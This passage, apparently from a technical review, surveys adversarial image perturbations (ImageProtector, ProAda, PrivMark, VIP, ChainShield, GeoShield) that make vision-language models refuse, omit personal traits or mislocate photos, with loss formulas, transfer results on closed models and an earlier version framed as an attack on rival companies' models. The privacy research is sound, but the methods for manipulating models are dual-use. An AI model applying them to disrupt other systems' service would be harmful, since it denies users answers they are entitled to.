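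The stranger can also use a different model. A perturbation computed on LLaVA-1.5 alone never made MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP refuse, and made Qwen-VL-Chat refuse only 3% of the time. Adding models to the search extends the protection to them but weakens it somewhat on the others. With all four included, refusal rates were 80% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, 70% on Qwen-VL-Chat and 60% on InstructBLIP.

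These figures come from only ten images. If six of the ten draw a refusal, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The test shows that one pattern can work on several models at once, but it is too small to show how well. It left out Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL, which need different software and image sizes.

The zeros are more informative, because MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have the same vision encoder. A perturbation computed on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 together made MiniGPT-4 refuse nine times out of ten and InstructBLIP never, a large difference even with only ten images. Sharing an encoder evidently isn't enough for a refusal to transfer, probably because this loss also tunes the pixels to everything after the encoder. Shao and colleagues did not measure whether InstructBLIP's answers became less accurate, so a weaker effect may have transferred.

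### The cost of refusing everything

Xing and colleagues mainly criticize ImageProtector for blocking harmless questions along with invasive ones, which they call "indiscriminate refusal". They measured the effect with OK-VQA, a benchmark whose questions about everyday images require some outside knowledge. ImageProtector cut accuracy from 62.3% to 34.0% on LLaVA-1.5, from 63.1% to 27.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 60.6% to 49.0% on InternVL3. Their own method, PrivMark, also lowers accuracy, to between 46% and 50% for the version that keeps personal traits out of descriptions.

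Shao and colleagues themselves report a stronger effect, with LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2 falling from 92% to 3% at the smaller budget of 8/255. The benchmarks differ, and the stand-in questions or the number of rounds may have differed too. Nobody disputes that the method makes a protected image nearly useless to the model it targets.

Perturbations computed on LLaVA-1.5 lowered the OK-VQA accuracy of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI has since replaced, from 73.4% to 51.8%, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to 70.2%. Xing and colleagues again attribute the drop to indiscriminate refusal, but they report only accuracy, which wrong answers would lower just as much. Wrong answers seem at least as likely, because refusals transferred poorly between open models.

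A defender of ImageProtector can reply that it was meant to block all analysis. Shao and colleagues define their problem as preventing models from analysing images, whatever the question, and their usability requirement covers only how the image looks to people. By that standard, a low OK-VQA score is a success. The broad aim also makes practical sense because harmless and invasive questions overlap. "What does the menu say?" is an innocent question about the terrace photo, but the answer may name the town. An owner who wanted to block only the dangerous questions would have to foresee every clue in the picture.

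However, Shao and colleagues found that the models also refused general-knowledge questions that had nothing to do with the picture, such as "What is a likely consequence of ignorance of rules?" With the protected image still in the conversation, the models refused 94%, 90% and 84% of these questions for exact, similar and general stand-ins, respectively. Refusing them protects nobody's privacy, and someone who opened a protected photo and then changed the subject in the same chat would find that the model refused most questions.

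An earlier version of the method was meant to cause that kind of trouble. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented the same loss, with the same results on LLaVA-1.5, as a way for one AI company to attack another. In this scenario, a company publishes altered images online, and people who ask a competitor's model about them get refusals, become frustrated and perhaps change provider. The attacker's own model had to keep working, so near-zero refusal rates on other models were a stated goal, although they are a weakness when the aim is privacy.

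This history doesn't make the method useless for privacy, but it does show that a blanket refusal also affects people the owner never meant to block. A stranger and a blind friend who uses an accessibility tool to hear what is in the picture both receive the same pixels. The targeted model refuses to answer either of them, and a different model would probably answer both. An owner may well accept that for a private holiday photo, but the method is poorly suited to a picture that the owner wants people to find by searching, or that some viewers need a machine to describe.

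## Hiding some information while leaving the rest readable

Selective methods try to hide only the private information in a photo and leave the rest readable to a model. Some separate private from harmless information by the question asked about the photo, others by the type of personal trait or by image region.

The same perturbed image can lead a model to refuse one question and answer another normally. In a model such as LLaVA, the vision encoder computes the same image vectors whatever the question is. The language model then combines those vectors with the words of the question, and how it uses them depends on the question. So a perturbation can, in principle, shift the vectors in a way that strongly affects the response to "Where is this?" but hardly changes the response to "Is it sunny?"

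### Refusing some questions and answering others

Fan and colleagues use nearly the same refusal loss as ImageProtector, but only for private questions, and add a second loss for all the others. With $R$ for a refusal such as "Unknown", $Q_p$ for the private questions and $Q_u$ for the rest, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{private}} = -\frac{1}{|Q_p|} \sum_{q \in Q_p} \log p(R \mid x+\delta, q), \qquad L_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|Q_u|} \sum_{q \in Q_u} \log p(R \mid x+\delta, q)$$

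The first loss falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse private questions, and the second, which has the opposite sign, falls as it becomes less likely to refuse the others. The signed-gradient loop minimises a weighted sum, $0.6\,L_{\text{private}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{other}}$. Every 80 rounds the program asks the model the questions, and it stops early if the model refuses all the private ones and none of the others.

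To test the method, Fan and colleagues built a benchmark called VPI-COCO from 522 photos in COCO, a public collection of everyday images. GPT-4o picked photos that look like social media posts and reveal something about a person. That person is visible in 223 of the photos, and the other 299 show nobody. For each photo, GPT-4o listed which of eight traits someone could infer (education, occupation, location, income, health, marital status, age and sex) and from which clues. Templates turned these lists into the private questions. The harmless questions come from VQA, an older set of questions about the same photos. The paper reports 2,709 private questions and 4,149 harmless ones, but its breakdown by private trait adds up to 4,149, so the two totals are probably swapped.

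The benchmark deliberately leaves out the true answers to the private questions, to avoid publishing facts about real people. A test can therefore count how many of those questions a model answers, but not how many it gets right. Fan and colleagues count the harmless questions in the same way, although VQA does supply correct answers for them. These are the shares of questions that three open models from 2023 answered before and after protection, at a budget of 6/255:

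| Model | Private questions answered | Other questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 77.5% → 23.6% | 95.2% → 90.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6% → 13.6% | 97.0% → 94.7% |
| Otter | 93.1% → 24.8% | 93.4% → 88.6% |

Without the second loss, BLIP-2 answered slightly fewer of the private questions (22.0%) but far fewer of the others (74.8%). For comparison, masking the private regions of the photos left BLIP-2 answering 60.7% of the private questions and 80.5% of the rest.

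The figures for private questions overstate the protection an owner should expect, because they include questions that the search used. When Fan and colleagues asked private questions that they had kept out of the search, InstructBLIP answered 31.6% and Otter 36.0%, compared with 13.6% and 12.3% for questions used in the search. InstructBLIP's figure in the table is also 13.6%. A stranger would make up their own questions, and the models would probably still answer about a third of those.

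Some traits are easier to hide than others. The share of location questions that models answered fell from about 88% to 17% for photos without people and 22% for photos with a person. Models still answered about 32% of the questions about occupation, perhaps because a uniform or a workplace is a strong clue.

### Keeping the original answer

The second loss of Fan and colleagues only makes refusals less likely. A model that calls the church on the terrace photo a lighthouse satisfies it as well as one that gets the building right. Bai and colleagues set a stricter goal for harmless questions with their method ProAda (short for "prompt-adapted"): the model should answer as it did before the owner changed the picture. If $f$ is the model's response, $q_p$ a private question and $q_u$ a harmless one, ProAda alternates between two problems:

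$$\min_{\delta} \max_{\delta_t} \; L_h\big(f(x+\delta,\; q_p+\delta_t),\; \text{"Unknown"}\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\delta} \; L_g\big(f(x+\delta,\; q_u),\; f(x,\; q_u)\big)$$

Both losses measure how far the response to the protected picture is from the wanted one, which is "Unknown" for private questions and the original answer for harmless ones. The program takes a step on a private question every round and a step on a harmless question every ninth round.

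The extra term $\delta_t$ is a small change to the vectors that represent the private question. Every fifth round, the program shifts these vectors to make the model less likely to say "Unknown", then adjusts the pixels to counter the shift. This is meant to cover more phrasings than the list of questions contains. But a shifted question can drift so far that it no longer concerns anything private, and the search would then block harmless questions too. To prevent this, the program runs a simple classifier on each shifted question and discards the shift if the question is no longer classified as private.

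Both the shifts and the classifier seem to be needed. In a version with the same number of steps for private and harmless questions, BLIP-2 said "Unknown" to 80.6% of private questions and kept 95.5% of its harmless answers. Without the shifts, those rates were 65.0% and 89.1%. With the shifts but without the classifier, they were 71.5% and 61.7%, so removing the classifier mostly harmed the harmless answers, as one would expect.

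The main test used 200 photos from 24 categories, such as credit cards, medicine, faces and landmarks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The search used a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the harmless ones, and the test used all of them. With ProAda, BLIP-2 answered "Unknown" to 93.0% of the private questions and kept 92.4% of its harmless answers. With CroPA, an earlier attack that shifts questions in a similar way but has no loss term to preserve harmless answers, the figures were 91.3% and 55.3%. On LLaVA-1.5, ProAda hid more (98.3%) but kept only 77.6% of the harmless answers.

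Some replies worked better than "Unknown". When Bai and colleagues used "I am sorry", the two rates on BLIP-2 rose to 98.5% and 97.3%, and with the single character "0" they reached 99.0% and 98.7%. The word "metaphor" worked only 35.5% of the time. The researchers found no pattern in the length or meaning of the replies that would explain these differences, so an owner would have to try several.

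How well these results carry over to a real stranger's questions depends on the two lists of questions, which are easy to tell apart. Most of the harmless questions are about whether an object is present, such as "Is a forest noticeable in the image?", while the private ones tend to mention names, numbers, addresses or bodies. The classifier, trained on about 20% of the questions, sorted them correctly about 90% of the time. The perturbation may therefore depend more on typical wording than on whether an answer would harm anyone.

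Some of the labels are also debatable. The private list includes "Is the card number obscured?" and the harmless list includes "What is the socioeconomic context implied by the image?" For the terrace photo, ProAda would try to preserve the answer to "Is there text in the image?" and block the answer to "Where is this landmark located?"

### Steering the model away from personal traits

PrivMark covers five traits: age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. Xing and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can reveal them. It may mention them unprompted when someone requests a description, or it may answer a direct question such as "What is the race of the person in the picture?" The goal is for the model to leave the traits out of descriptions while keeping everything else, and to refuse direct questions about them.

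The method first identifies what happens inside the model when it withholds a trait. It uses contrastive pairs, which are two responses to the same image and prompt that differ only in the behaviour of interest. In a pair of descriptions, one might mention a person on a park bench and the other a young Asian woman with brown eyes on the same bench. For direct questions, one response is a refusal and the other an answer. Xing and colleagues took 4,397 description pairs and 4,526 question pairs from Safe-LLaVA, a dataset of training examples with cleaned-up counterparts.

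The program feeds both responses of a pair through the model and records the hidden states, the vectors that the language model computes for each token in each layer. It subtracts one set from the other and averages the differences over all tokens and pairs. With $H_t^\ell$ for the hidden state of token $t$ in layer $\ell$, $y^+$ for the discreet response and $y^-$ for the revealing one, the result is

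$$v^\ell = \text{average of } \left( H_t^\ell(x, q, y^+) - H_t^\ell(x, q, y^-) \right)$$

The steering vector points from "reveals the trait" towards "doesn't reveal it". Averaging over thousands of pairs removes most details specific to one photo, such as a bench.

The second stage looks for pixels that move the hidden states in that direction. If $\Delta H_t^\ell$ is the change that the perturbation causes at a token, the loss is the negative cosine between the change and the steering vector, averaged over tokens and added up over three or four middle layers:

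$$L = -\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \cos\left(\Delta H_t^\ell, v^\ell\right)$$

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For descriptions, $T$ covers every token from the start of the image to the end of the prompt. For refusals, $T$ contains only the last token before the answer, because that token's hidden state determines the answer's first word.

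The cosine ignores how long the change is, and this is why the method also needs a penalty. Suppose the hidden states had only two dimensions and the steering vector pointed along the first. A change of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with it, and so does a change of (6, 8), although the second moves the state twice as far sideways. Sideways movement can disturb whatever else the model is doing. The penalty is the squared length of the sideways part, which is 16 in the first case and 64 in the second:

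$$L_{\text{off-axis}} = \left\lVert \Delta H - (\Delta H \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The penalty enters the total with a weight of 0.1.

In all three models that Xing and colleagues used, the steering vectors for descriptions and for refusals were nearly at right angles. Moving along one therefore does almost nothing for the other, and the main results come from two separate perturbations for each photo. The test, BioleakBench, has 400 photos of people, each with three requests for a description and one direct question. At PrivMark's default budget of 26/255, the results were as follows:

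| Model | Trait mentions removed | OK-VQA accuracy (description version) | Direct questions refused | OK-VQA accuracy (refusal version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.8% | 62.3% → 47.6% | 2.8% → 72.7% | 62.3% → 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.4% | 63.1% → 50.0% | 9.0% → 56.7% | 63.1% → 51.9% |
| InternVL3 | 85.9% | 60.6% → 45.5% | 53.7% → 85.7% | 60.6% → 54.4% |

An owner can publish only one file and doesn't know whether a stranger will ask for a description or put a direct question. A single perturbation with both goals is therefore the more realistic test, but it hides less than either single-goal version and reduces accuracy more. On LLaVA-1.5, it removed 47.8% of the mentions and produced refusals to 53.2% of the direct questions, with an OK-VQA accuracy of 43.6%. On Qwen2.5-VL, it removed 58.8% of the mentions and produced refusals to 43.7% of the questions, with an accuracy of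 40.3%.

The averages hide large differences between traits. On Qwen2.5-VL, the refusal version blocked almost every question about race (99.7%) and weight (96.3%), but only 32.4% of those about age and 16.8% of those about eye colour. On LLaVA-1.5, PrivMark removed only 23.3% of the mentions of gender from descriptions. Xing and colleagues point out that a model indicates a gender whenever it writes "he" or "woman", but can describe a scene without mentioning anyone's eyes.

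The comparison uses the harmonic mean of the privacy score and OK-VQA accuracy, which is high only if both are high. In four of six comparisons, PrivMark scored highest among the methods that change only the image. SelectivePrivacy, an anonymiser that obscures the people in a picture, scored highest in the other two. It scored 62.2 against PrivMark's 58.1 for descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL, and 60.8 against 59.5 for descriptions by InternVL3.

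SelectivePrivacy removed at least 95% of the mentions on those two models, with a similar drop in OK-VQA accuracy, but it damaged the descriptions more than PrivMark did. Xing and colleagues measured how many of the remaining words a description shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. SelectivePrivacy scored 0.16 to 0.18 on those models, and PrivMark scored 0.38 to 0.45. Anonymisers are also unsuitable for owners who want friends to see the people in the photo.

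ImageProtector made LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL refuse direct questions more often than PrivMark did, but it did worse overall in those comparisons because its OK-VQA accuracy was much lower.

The harmonic mean should also be compared with the score for an unaltered photo. InternVL3 refuses so many direct questions that an unaltered photo scores 56.9, and coarse pixelation scores 59.0. PrivMark has the best result for that model at 66.6, which is only about ten points above the unaltered photo.

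The steering vectors seem to work even without changing the image. Someone who runs the model can add them directly to its hidden states, which removed 79.7% of the mentions on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 59.8% for perturbing the image. On InternVL3, however, perturbing the image removed more (85.9% against 64.0%). Part of PrivMark's success on InternVL3 may come from a general loss of detail, because its description version also cut OK-VQA accuracy by a quarter.

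### Hiding one area of the picture

Sometimes the owner knows which part of a photo needs hiding, such as a friend's face or a menu. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lets the owner draw a box around that area and is designed to stop the vision encoder from using it. The method doesn't need any questions, or even the language model.

The method relies on attention, which lets information flow between patches in the encoder. In each layer, the encoder computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every pair of patches, which determines how much patch $i$ takes from patch $j$. The weights for each patch $i$ add up to 1. The encoder also computes a value vector $V_j$ for each patch, which holds the information available to other patches. Patch $i$ then receives the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} V_j$. Information about the face can reach the vectors of other patches only through these products.

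VIP makes both factors small for the patches inside the box, across all the attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) in the chosen layers:

$$L = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{\text{heads}} \left( \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in \text{box}} A_{ij} + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{box}} \lVert V_j \rVert \right)$$

For example, a patch with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 10 contributes a vector of length 2. If the perturbation lowers the weight to 0.05 and the value vector's length to 4, the contribution shrinks to a length of 0.2.

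The number of layers to target depends on the model. The first layer was enough for LLaVA-1.5, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP needed the first 24 to get good results with little visible damage. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues targeted 32 layers, the models detected most of the hidden objects again. They think this happens because each vector deep in the encoder mixes information from many patches, so the vector for a patch in the box no longer represents that part of the picture. Attention maps from BLIP-2 support this explanation. Up to about layer 24, patches mostly draw on themselves and their neighbours, but this pattern fades in later layers.

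The test used 1,000 ImageNet photos with a labelled object in each box, all of which the models had detected before protection. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues then asked whether the protected images contained any such object. The answer was yes for 1.7% of the photos with LLaVA-1.5, the、basis for their claim of a 98% drop, 6.1% with BLIP-2 and 10.5% with InstructBLIP. These runs had no limit on the change to each pixel. With a limit of 20/255, detection rose to 30.8% on BLIP-2 and 39.6% on InstructBLIP.

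A "no" to this question is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program stopped altering an image once the model no longer detected the object, and the test is close to that stopping condition. In a variant that shrank only the value vectors, LLaVA-1.5 often named something related instead, such as "bird" for a hen. The model could therefore answer "no" when asked about a hen and still identify fairly well what was there. That may be enough protection for a face or a licence plate, but "a Mediterranean church" gives a stranger most of what they need even without the church's name.

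There is also little evidence that the rest of the picture stays readable. The boxes covered about 62% of the image on average, leaving little else to describe. Captions of the protected and original photos had a similarity of 0.51 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.30 on the other two models, on a scale where 1 means the same. Some drop is unavoidable because a caption that leaves out the main object differs from the original. A direct test would have asked the models about the background.

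Xing and colleagues found that VIP removed 98% to 99% of the trait mentions from descriptions of the photos of people in BioleakBench. However, the descriptions shared hardly any other words with the originals (a score of about 0.1). The method is better suited to hiding a small detail in a large scene. In the terrace photo, it could perhaps hide the menu, but no single box covers the tiles, the plants and the light.

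*From Privacy Chains to ChainShield* (Liu, Le and Carlsson, 2025) addresses what it calls privacy chains, in which someone queries a model about many photos and assembles the answers into a timeline of a person's life. ChainShield uses no box or list of questions. It changes a photo so that the vision encoder's output resembles its output for a harmless picture, in most of the tests a group of sheep beside a brick building.

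With a perturbation of 8/255, the share of answers that named the right celebrity fell from 50.3% to 0.1% on BLIP-2, but only from 6.0% to 3.8% on LLaVA-1.6. On PaliGemma it fell from 17.9% to 3.5%, but this took a perturbation of 16/255. The method isn't really selective, because when the substitution fully works, the model describes sheep whatever the photo shows. When it partly works, the description mixes the two. For example, PaliGemma described a man with a sheep tattooed on his shoulder when the tattoo in the photo was a dragon.

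Liu and colleagues tested whether the protected photos remain useful by using image segmentation software, which outlines objects. The outlines in the original and protected photos overlapped by 70% to 93%. This suggests that a platform's other tools might still work, but the test doesn't show whether a vision-language model can still answer harmless questions.

### What usefulness costs

How much privacy an owner has to give up to keep a photo useful depends on the balance between the two goals in the search. Fan and colleagues varied the weights of their two losses on BLIP-2 at 6/255:

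| Weight on private / other questions | Private questions answered | Other questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0 | 22.0% | 74.8% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 22.3% | 79.7% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 23.6% | 90.5% |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 38.3% | 91.1% |

As the weight on the other questions increases to 0.4, the share of them that BLIP-2 answers rises by 16 points, while the share of private questions it answers rises by less than 2. The next increase in weight adds only half a point on the other questions but almost 15 points on the private ones.

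The shape of the second loss may explain the sudden change. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes less likely to refuse a harmless question. Lowering the probability of such a refusal from 1% to 0.01% makes no practical difference, but at a weight of 0.4 it lowers the total loss by 1.84. Raising the probability of refusing a private question from 20% to 100% lowers the total by only 0.97 at a weight of 0.6. A heavier weight on harmless questions therefore uses more of the limited pixel budget on improvements that nobody would notice. A loss that stopped falling once the probability of refusing a harmless question was small enough would avoid this.

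ProAda shows a similar trade-off. Changing the ratio of steps on private questions to steps on harmless ones from 1:1 to 9:1 raised the share of "Unknown" replies from 80.6% to 93.0%, but lowered the share of preserved answers from 95.5% to 92.4%.

PrivMark has no loss term for harmless questions. Xing and colleagues rely on the pixel limit and the choice of direction to keep the picture useful. The description version loses 21% to 25% of the original OK-VQA accuracy, and the refusal version loses 7% to 18%. The refusal version also works with a smaller pixel limit. On LLaVA-1.5, refusals had levelled off at 75% to 80% by 8/255, while the suppression of trait mentions began to rise sharply only at 16/255. This is probably because a refusal depends on a single hidden state just before the first word, whereas a discreet description has to avoid the trait in every sentence.

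We can't conclude from the reported numbers that methods with a loss term for harmless questions keep more of a photo's usefulness than PrivMark does, because each paper measures usefulness differently. Fan and colleagues count answers of any kind, Bai and colleagues count answers that resemble the original, and Xing and colleagues count correct answers.

A model can answer far more questions than it answers correctly. The attack by Qi and colleagues roughly halved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy but caused hardly any refusals, so judged by refusals alone, it would have left a picture almost as usable as before. BLIP-2's 90.5% on VPI-COCO is therefore an upper limit on the share of harmless questions it answered correctly.

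The test Bai and colleagues use to decide whether an answer was preserved might miss a change from "yes" to "no". An answer passes if its BERTScore, which compares the vectors a language model gives to the words of two texts, is above 0.9. They call this threshold strict because even good machine translations usually score lower. But most of their harmless questions call for a "yes", a "no" or a number, and words that occur in the same contexts tend to have similar vectors. The paper doesn't report how often such changes passed.

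### What counts as a leak

Measuring how well the private information is hidden is even harder, because a description can reveal it in many different words. Xing and colleagues mainly count keywords such as "elderly", "Asian", "brown eyes" or "she". They measure suppression as the drop in the number of these words compared with the model's description of the unaltered photo. Their lists avoid false alarms, such as counting "black cat" as a mention of race, but miss mentions of age such as "in her thirties".

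The number of traits mentioned also depends on the description's length. A model that writes half as much will mention fewer traits even if it has detected all of them, and one that refuses or produces nonsense gets a perfect score. A suppression rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much of the description survived.

Xing and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the refusals and to count disclosures in any wording. By this count, PrivMark's suppression was 6 to 9 percentage points lower than with keywords on all three models, for example 77.6% instead of 85.9% on InternVL3. On Qwen2.5-VL, pixelation moved slightly ahead of PrivMark, at 62.7% against 62.4%. PrivMark's refusal rates hardly changed, but those of the method that adds steering vectors directly to the hidden states were 15 to 21 points lower than with phrase matching, so the choice of measure can change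 a comparison considerably.

A model judge makes its own errors, and comparing it with a keyword list can't reveal mistakes that both make. In the ChainShield study, Liu and colleagues did check their keywords against human judgment, by hand-labelling 6,000 answers about cars and 6,000 about tattoos, for both original and protected photos. At least 97% of the answers that the keywords flagged were real leaks by the study's definition, and the keywords found at least 92% of all leaks. Keyword counts can therefore work well when the private information is narrow and concrete.

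The definition of a leak is the weaker part. For cars, it covered any mention of a brand, or any number after a word such as "plate". The models read the full plate correctly in only 1.37% of the cases with a flagged plate, so the count greatly overstates how many plate numbers were revealed. But when Liu and colleagues ran MiniCPM-V, another open model, on the unprotected photos that the first models had flagged, it read 87.1% of the plates correctly. Even an answer without the correct plate number can therefore help a stranger choose which photos to examine more closely.

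Neither keyword matching nor a judge that only looks for disclosures can distinguish knowledge from guessing. BioleakBench doesn't record anyone's true age or race, so a confident wrong answer also counts as a leak. When VIP hid the person from the encoder, LLaVA-1.5 refused only 3.4% of the direct questions, about as few as for unaltered photos. If the model could no longer see the person, most of its answers were guesses that would have told a stranger little, even though VIP gives almost no protection when measured by refusal rate.

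A test closer to the owner's concern would check whether a stranger's conclusions after questioning the model are true. For the terrace photo, an evaluator could ask the model fifty harmless questions about the roof tiles, the plants and the language of the menu, then give only the answers to a second model that has to name the town. Selective methods are more vulnerable to this kind of inference than ImageProtector because they are designed to keep those answers intact. The ChainShield study comes closest to such a test with its timelines from many photos, but it measures protection one answer at a time.

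## Misleading closed models through surrogate encoders

If the stranger uploads the terrace photo to a commercial chatbot, the owner can't run the search on that model without its weights. ImageProtector's refusals almost never carried over from one open model to another, so its perturbations are unlikely to cause refusals in a closed one. Several newer methods compute the perturbation on open vision encoders, without using a language model or trying to control the chatbot's words. They rely on the closed model's encoder making similar mistakes.

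### Why the effect can carry over

*Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that attacks on a model's perception usually transfer better than jailbreaks do. One plausible reason is that refusals depend on the language model and its safety training, which differ between companies. Even different vision encoders have more in common, because many learn from large, overlapping collections of web photos and all have to respond to the same things, such as roofs, faces and lettering.

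The usual technique is feature matching, which ChainShield uses to make a photo resemble a picture of sheep. To hide a location, the owner picks a target photo $x_t$ taken far away, say a street in Osaka. With $f_i$ for the $i$-th surrogate encoder, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_i \left[ 1 - \cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x_t)\big) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

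GeoShield (Liu et al.) credits an earlier attack with showing that matching an image to another image transfers better than matching it to a text.

Using an ensemble of encoders makes the search depend less on the quirks of any one. Suppose that, for each colour value, an encoder's gradient has a part of size 1 that all encoders share and a part of size 3 that is specific to that encoder. With a single encoder, the specific part determines most of the gradient's signs. If the specific parts are independent, averaging over three encoders shrinks them to 3/√3, or about 1.7, and averaging over thirteen shrinks them to about 0.8, so the shared part determines most of the signs. This estimate is optimistic because encoders from the same family also share some of their quirks.

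Random crops make a pattern less likely to depend on one exact position or scale, which matters because the owner doesn't know how a closed model will resize or divide the photo. M-Attack, a 2025 method that later papers use as a baseline, cuts out a random part of the photo in each round and resizes it before encoding, so the pattern has to work on hundreds of different crops.

### How GeoShield separates the place from the scene

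Matching the terrace photo to a street in Osaka may make the model describe things that aren't in the picture. The search also uses part of its budget to hide the table and the wine glasses, which don't reveal the location. Liu and colleagues designed GeoShield, published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, to avoid both problems. It uses no target photo and tries to remove only the information about the place.

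The program first asks a VLM, by default GPT-4o, to describe the photo in detail without place names, landmarks or other geographical clues. For the terrace, the description might be "two people at a table outdoors, with an old building behind them". Each surrogate is a version of CLIP, which has an image encoder $f_i$ and a text encoder $g_i$ that produce comparable vectors. The program encodes the description $T$ and subtracts the result from the image's vector:

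$$z_i^{\text{geo}} = f_i(x) - g_i(T)$$

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the first for the scene and the second for the place. If the photo's vector were (0.8, 0.6) and the description's (0.8, 0), the difference would be (0, 0.6), which contains only the place. Real vectors don't separate scene from place so neatly, and the difference also includes anything else the description leaves out, such as the colour of a shirt. CLIP's image and text vectors also tend to lie in separate regions of their shared space, so part of the difference is unrelated to the place.

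Next, the VLM lists things in the photo that could reveal the location, such as "TV tower", "street signs" or "European architecture". An object detector draws a box around each one, and the program encodes the contents of each box $k$ separately as a vector $b_i^k$.

The search compares these vectors with those of the cut-outs that GeoShield takes from the perturbed photo in each round: $f_i^{\text{whole}}$ for the random crop of the whole image, and $f_i^{\text{patch}}$ for the average of the small random patches. With $S$ for cosine similarity, the loss is

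$$L = \sum_i \Big\{ S(f_i^{\text{whole}}, z_i^{\text{geo}}) + S(f_i^{\text{patch}}, z_i^{\text{geo}}) + \alpha \sum_k \big[ S(f_i^{\text{whole}}, b_i^k) + S(f_i^{\text{patch}}, b_i^k) \big] - \beta \big[ S(f_i^{\text{whole}}, g_i(T)) + S(f_i^{\text{patch}}, g_i(T)) \big] \Big\}$$

Minimising it pushes the photo's vector away from those of the place and each revealing object, and pulls it towards that of the description without a location. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance these effects. In the two-number example, moving the photo's vector from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0) would lower its similarity to the place vector from 0.6 to 0 and raise its similarity to the description from 0.8 to 1.

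To see which parts of the method mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the average distance between GPT-4o's guess and the true location. With the full method, the error was 7,564 km. (Two random points on the globe are about 10,000 km apart on average.) The error fell to 4,481 km without the subtraction step and to 4,932 km without the joint treatment of whole image and patches. Removing the boxes lowered it only to 7,046 km, but on o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, removing them lowered the error from 6,780 to 5,840 km.

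One practical drawback is that GPT-4o receives the unprotected photo. An owner who doesn't want to send it to OpenAI could have an open model write the description and list the objects, but the protection might be weaker if that model overlooks clues.

### Results on Street View photos

The main test used 1,602 Google Street View images from 88 countries, resized to 640 × 640 pixels. With three CLIP models as surrogates and a budget of 8/255, GeoShield changed the share of photos that four closed models located correctly as follows:

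| Model | Within 1 km | Within 200 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3% → 1.1% | 41.6% → 7.6% | 90.6% → 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.1% → 1.4% | 48.5% → 9.1% | 92.8% → 37.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.9% → 0.1% | 27.5% → 5.2% | 78.1% → 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 8.7% → 4.7% | 47.6% → 32.4% | 93.5% → 80.9% |

For the first three models, this is strong evidence that a perturbation can work on a model its designer has never had access to. GPT-4o located about 117 of the original photos and 18 of the protected ones to within 1 km. Random noise had hardly any effect, with GPT-4o locating 6.9% of the noisy photos within 1 km and 90.7% within 2,500 km.

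Gemini 2.5 is the exception. It still placed four out of five protected photos within 2,500 km, and of the photos it had located within 1 km before protection, it still located more than half that precisely. One guess is that its encoder differs more from CLIP than the other models' encoders do. A photo's owner can't know in advance which closed model will resist the protection.

M-Attack was the most effective of the earlier methods, but it was much less effective than GeoShield. It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 3.3% within 1 km and 71.1% within 2,500 km, and Gemini 2.5's to 6.1% and 86.3%. With AnyAttack, which uses a trained network to generate perturbations, GPT-4o still located 87.3% of the photos to within 2,500 km.

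Part of GeoShield's lead comes from the size of the test images, because the earlier methods enlarge a small pattern. As images grew from 224 to 640 pixels, those methods lost much of their effect, M-Attack most of all, while GeoShield's stayed about the same.

Liu and colleagues picked the earlier methods' target photos at random from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, which also put those methods at a disadvantage because nothing focused the search on location. To account for this, they also ran versions of two earlier attacks that push the photo's vector away from the original without using a target. GeoShield still caused larger errors at both 8/255 and 16/255, so its advantage doesn't depend on badly chosen targets.

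A second test used about 3,000 geotagged photos from Im2GPS3k, which draws on sources such as Flickr. The published results for GeoShield contain an error, because they put 20.0% of GPT-4o's guesses within 750 km but only 5.8% within 2,500 km. The neighbouring numbers for GPT-4.1 may also be in the wrong columns. The figures for the other two models are internally consistent, and Gemini 2.5 was again more resistant than Claude 3.5. Claude 3.5's accuracy fell from 9.1% to 2.4% within 1 km and from 77.1% to 30.1% within 2,500 km. Gemini 2.5's fell from 18.2% to 10.4% within 1 km and from 86.4% to 55.3% within 2,500 km.

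GeoShield is also meant to keep descriptions of the photo accurate, but the evidence that it succeeds is thin. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's descriptions before and after protection using ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share. GeoShield scored 0.29, M-Attack 0.26, and AnyAttack 0.31. Since AnyAttack barely affected GPT-4o's location guesses, a score near 0.31 may only reflect how much GPT-4o's wording varies from one description to the next. Comparing two descriptions of the same unaltered photo would show whether it does. On LLaVA-1.5, GeoShield scored 0.41, close to M-Attack's 0.39 and well below AnyAttack's 0.59, so it seems to change that model's descriptions.

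### Weaker transfer, and the comparison with random noise

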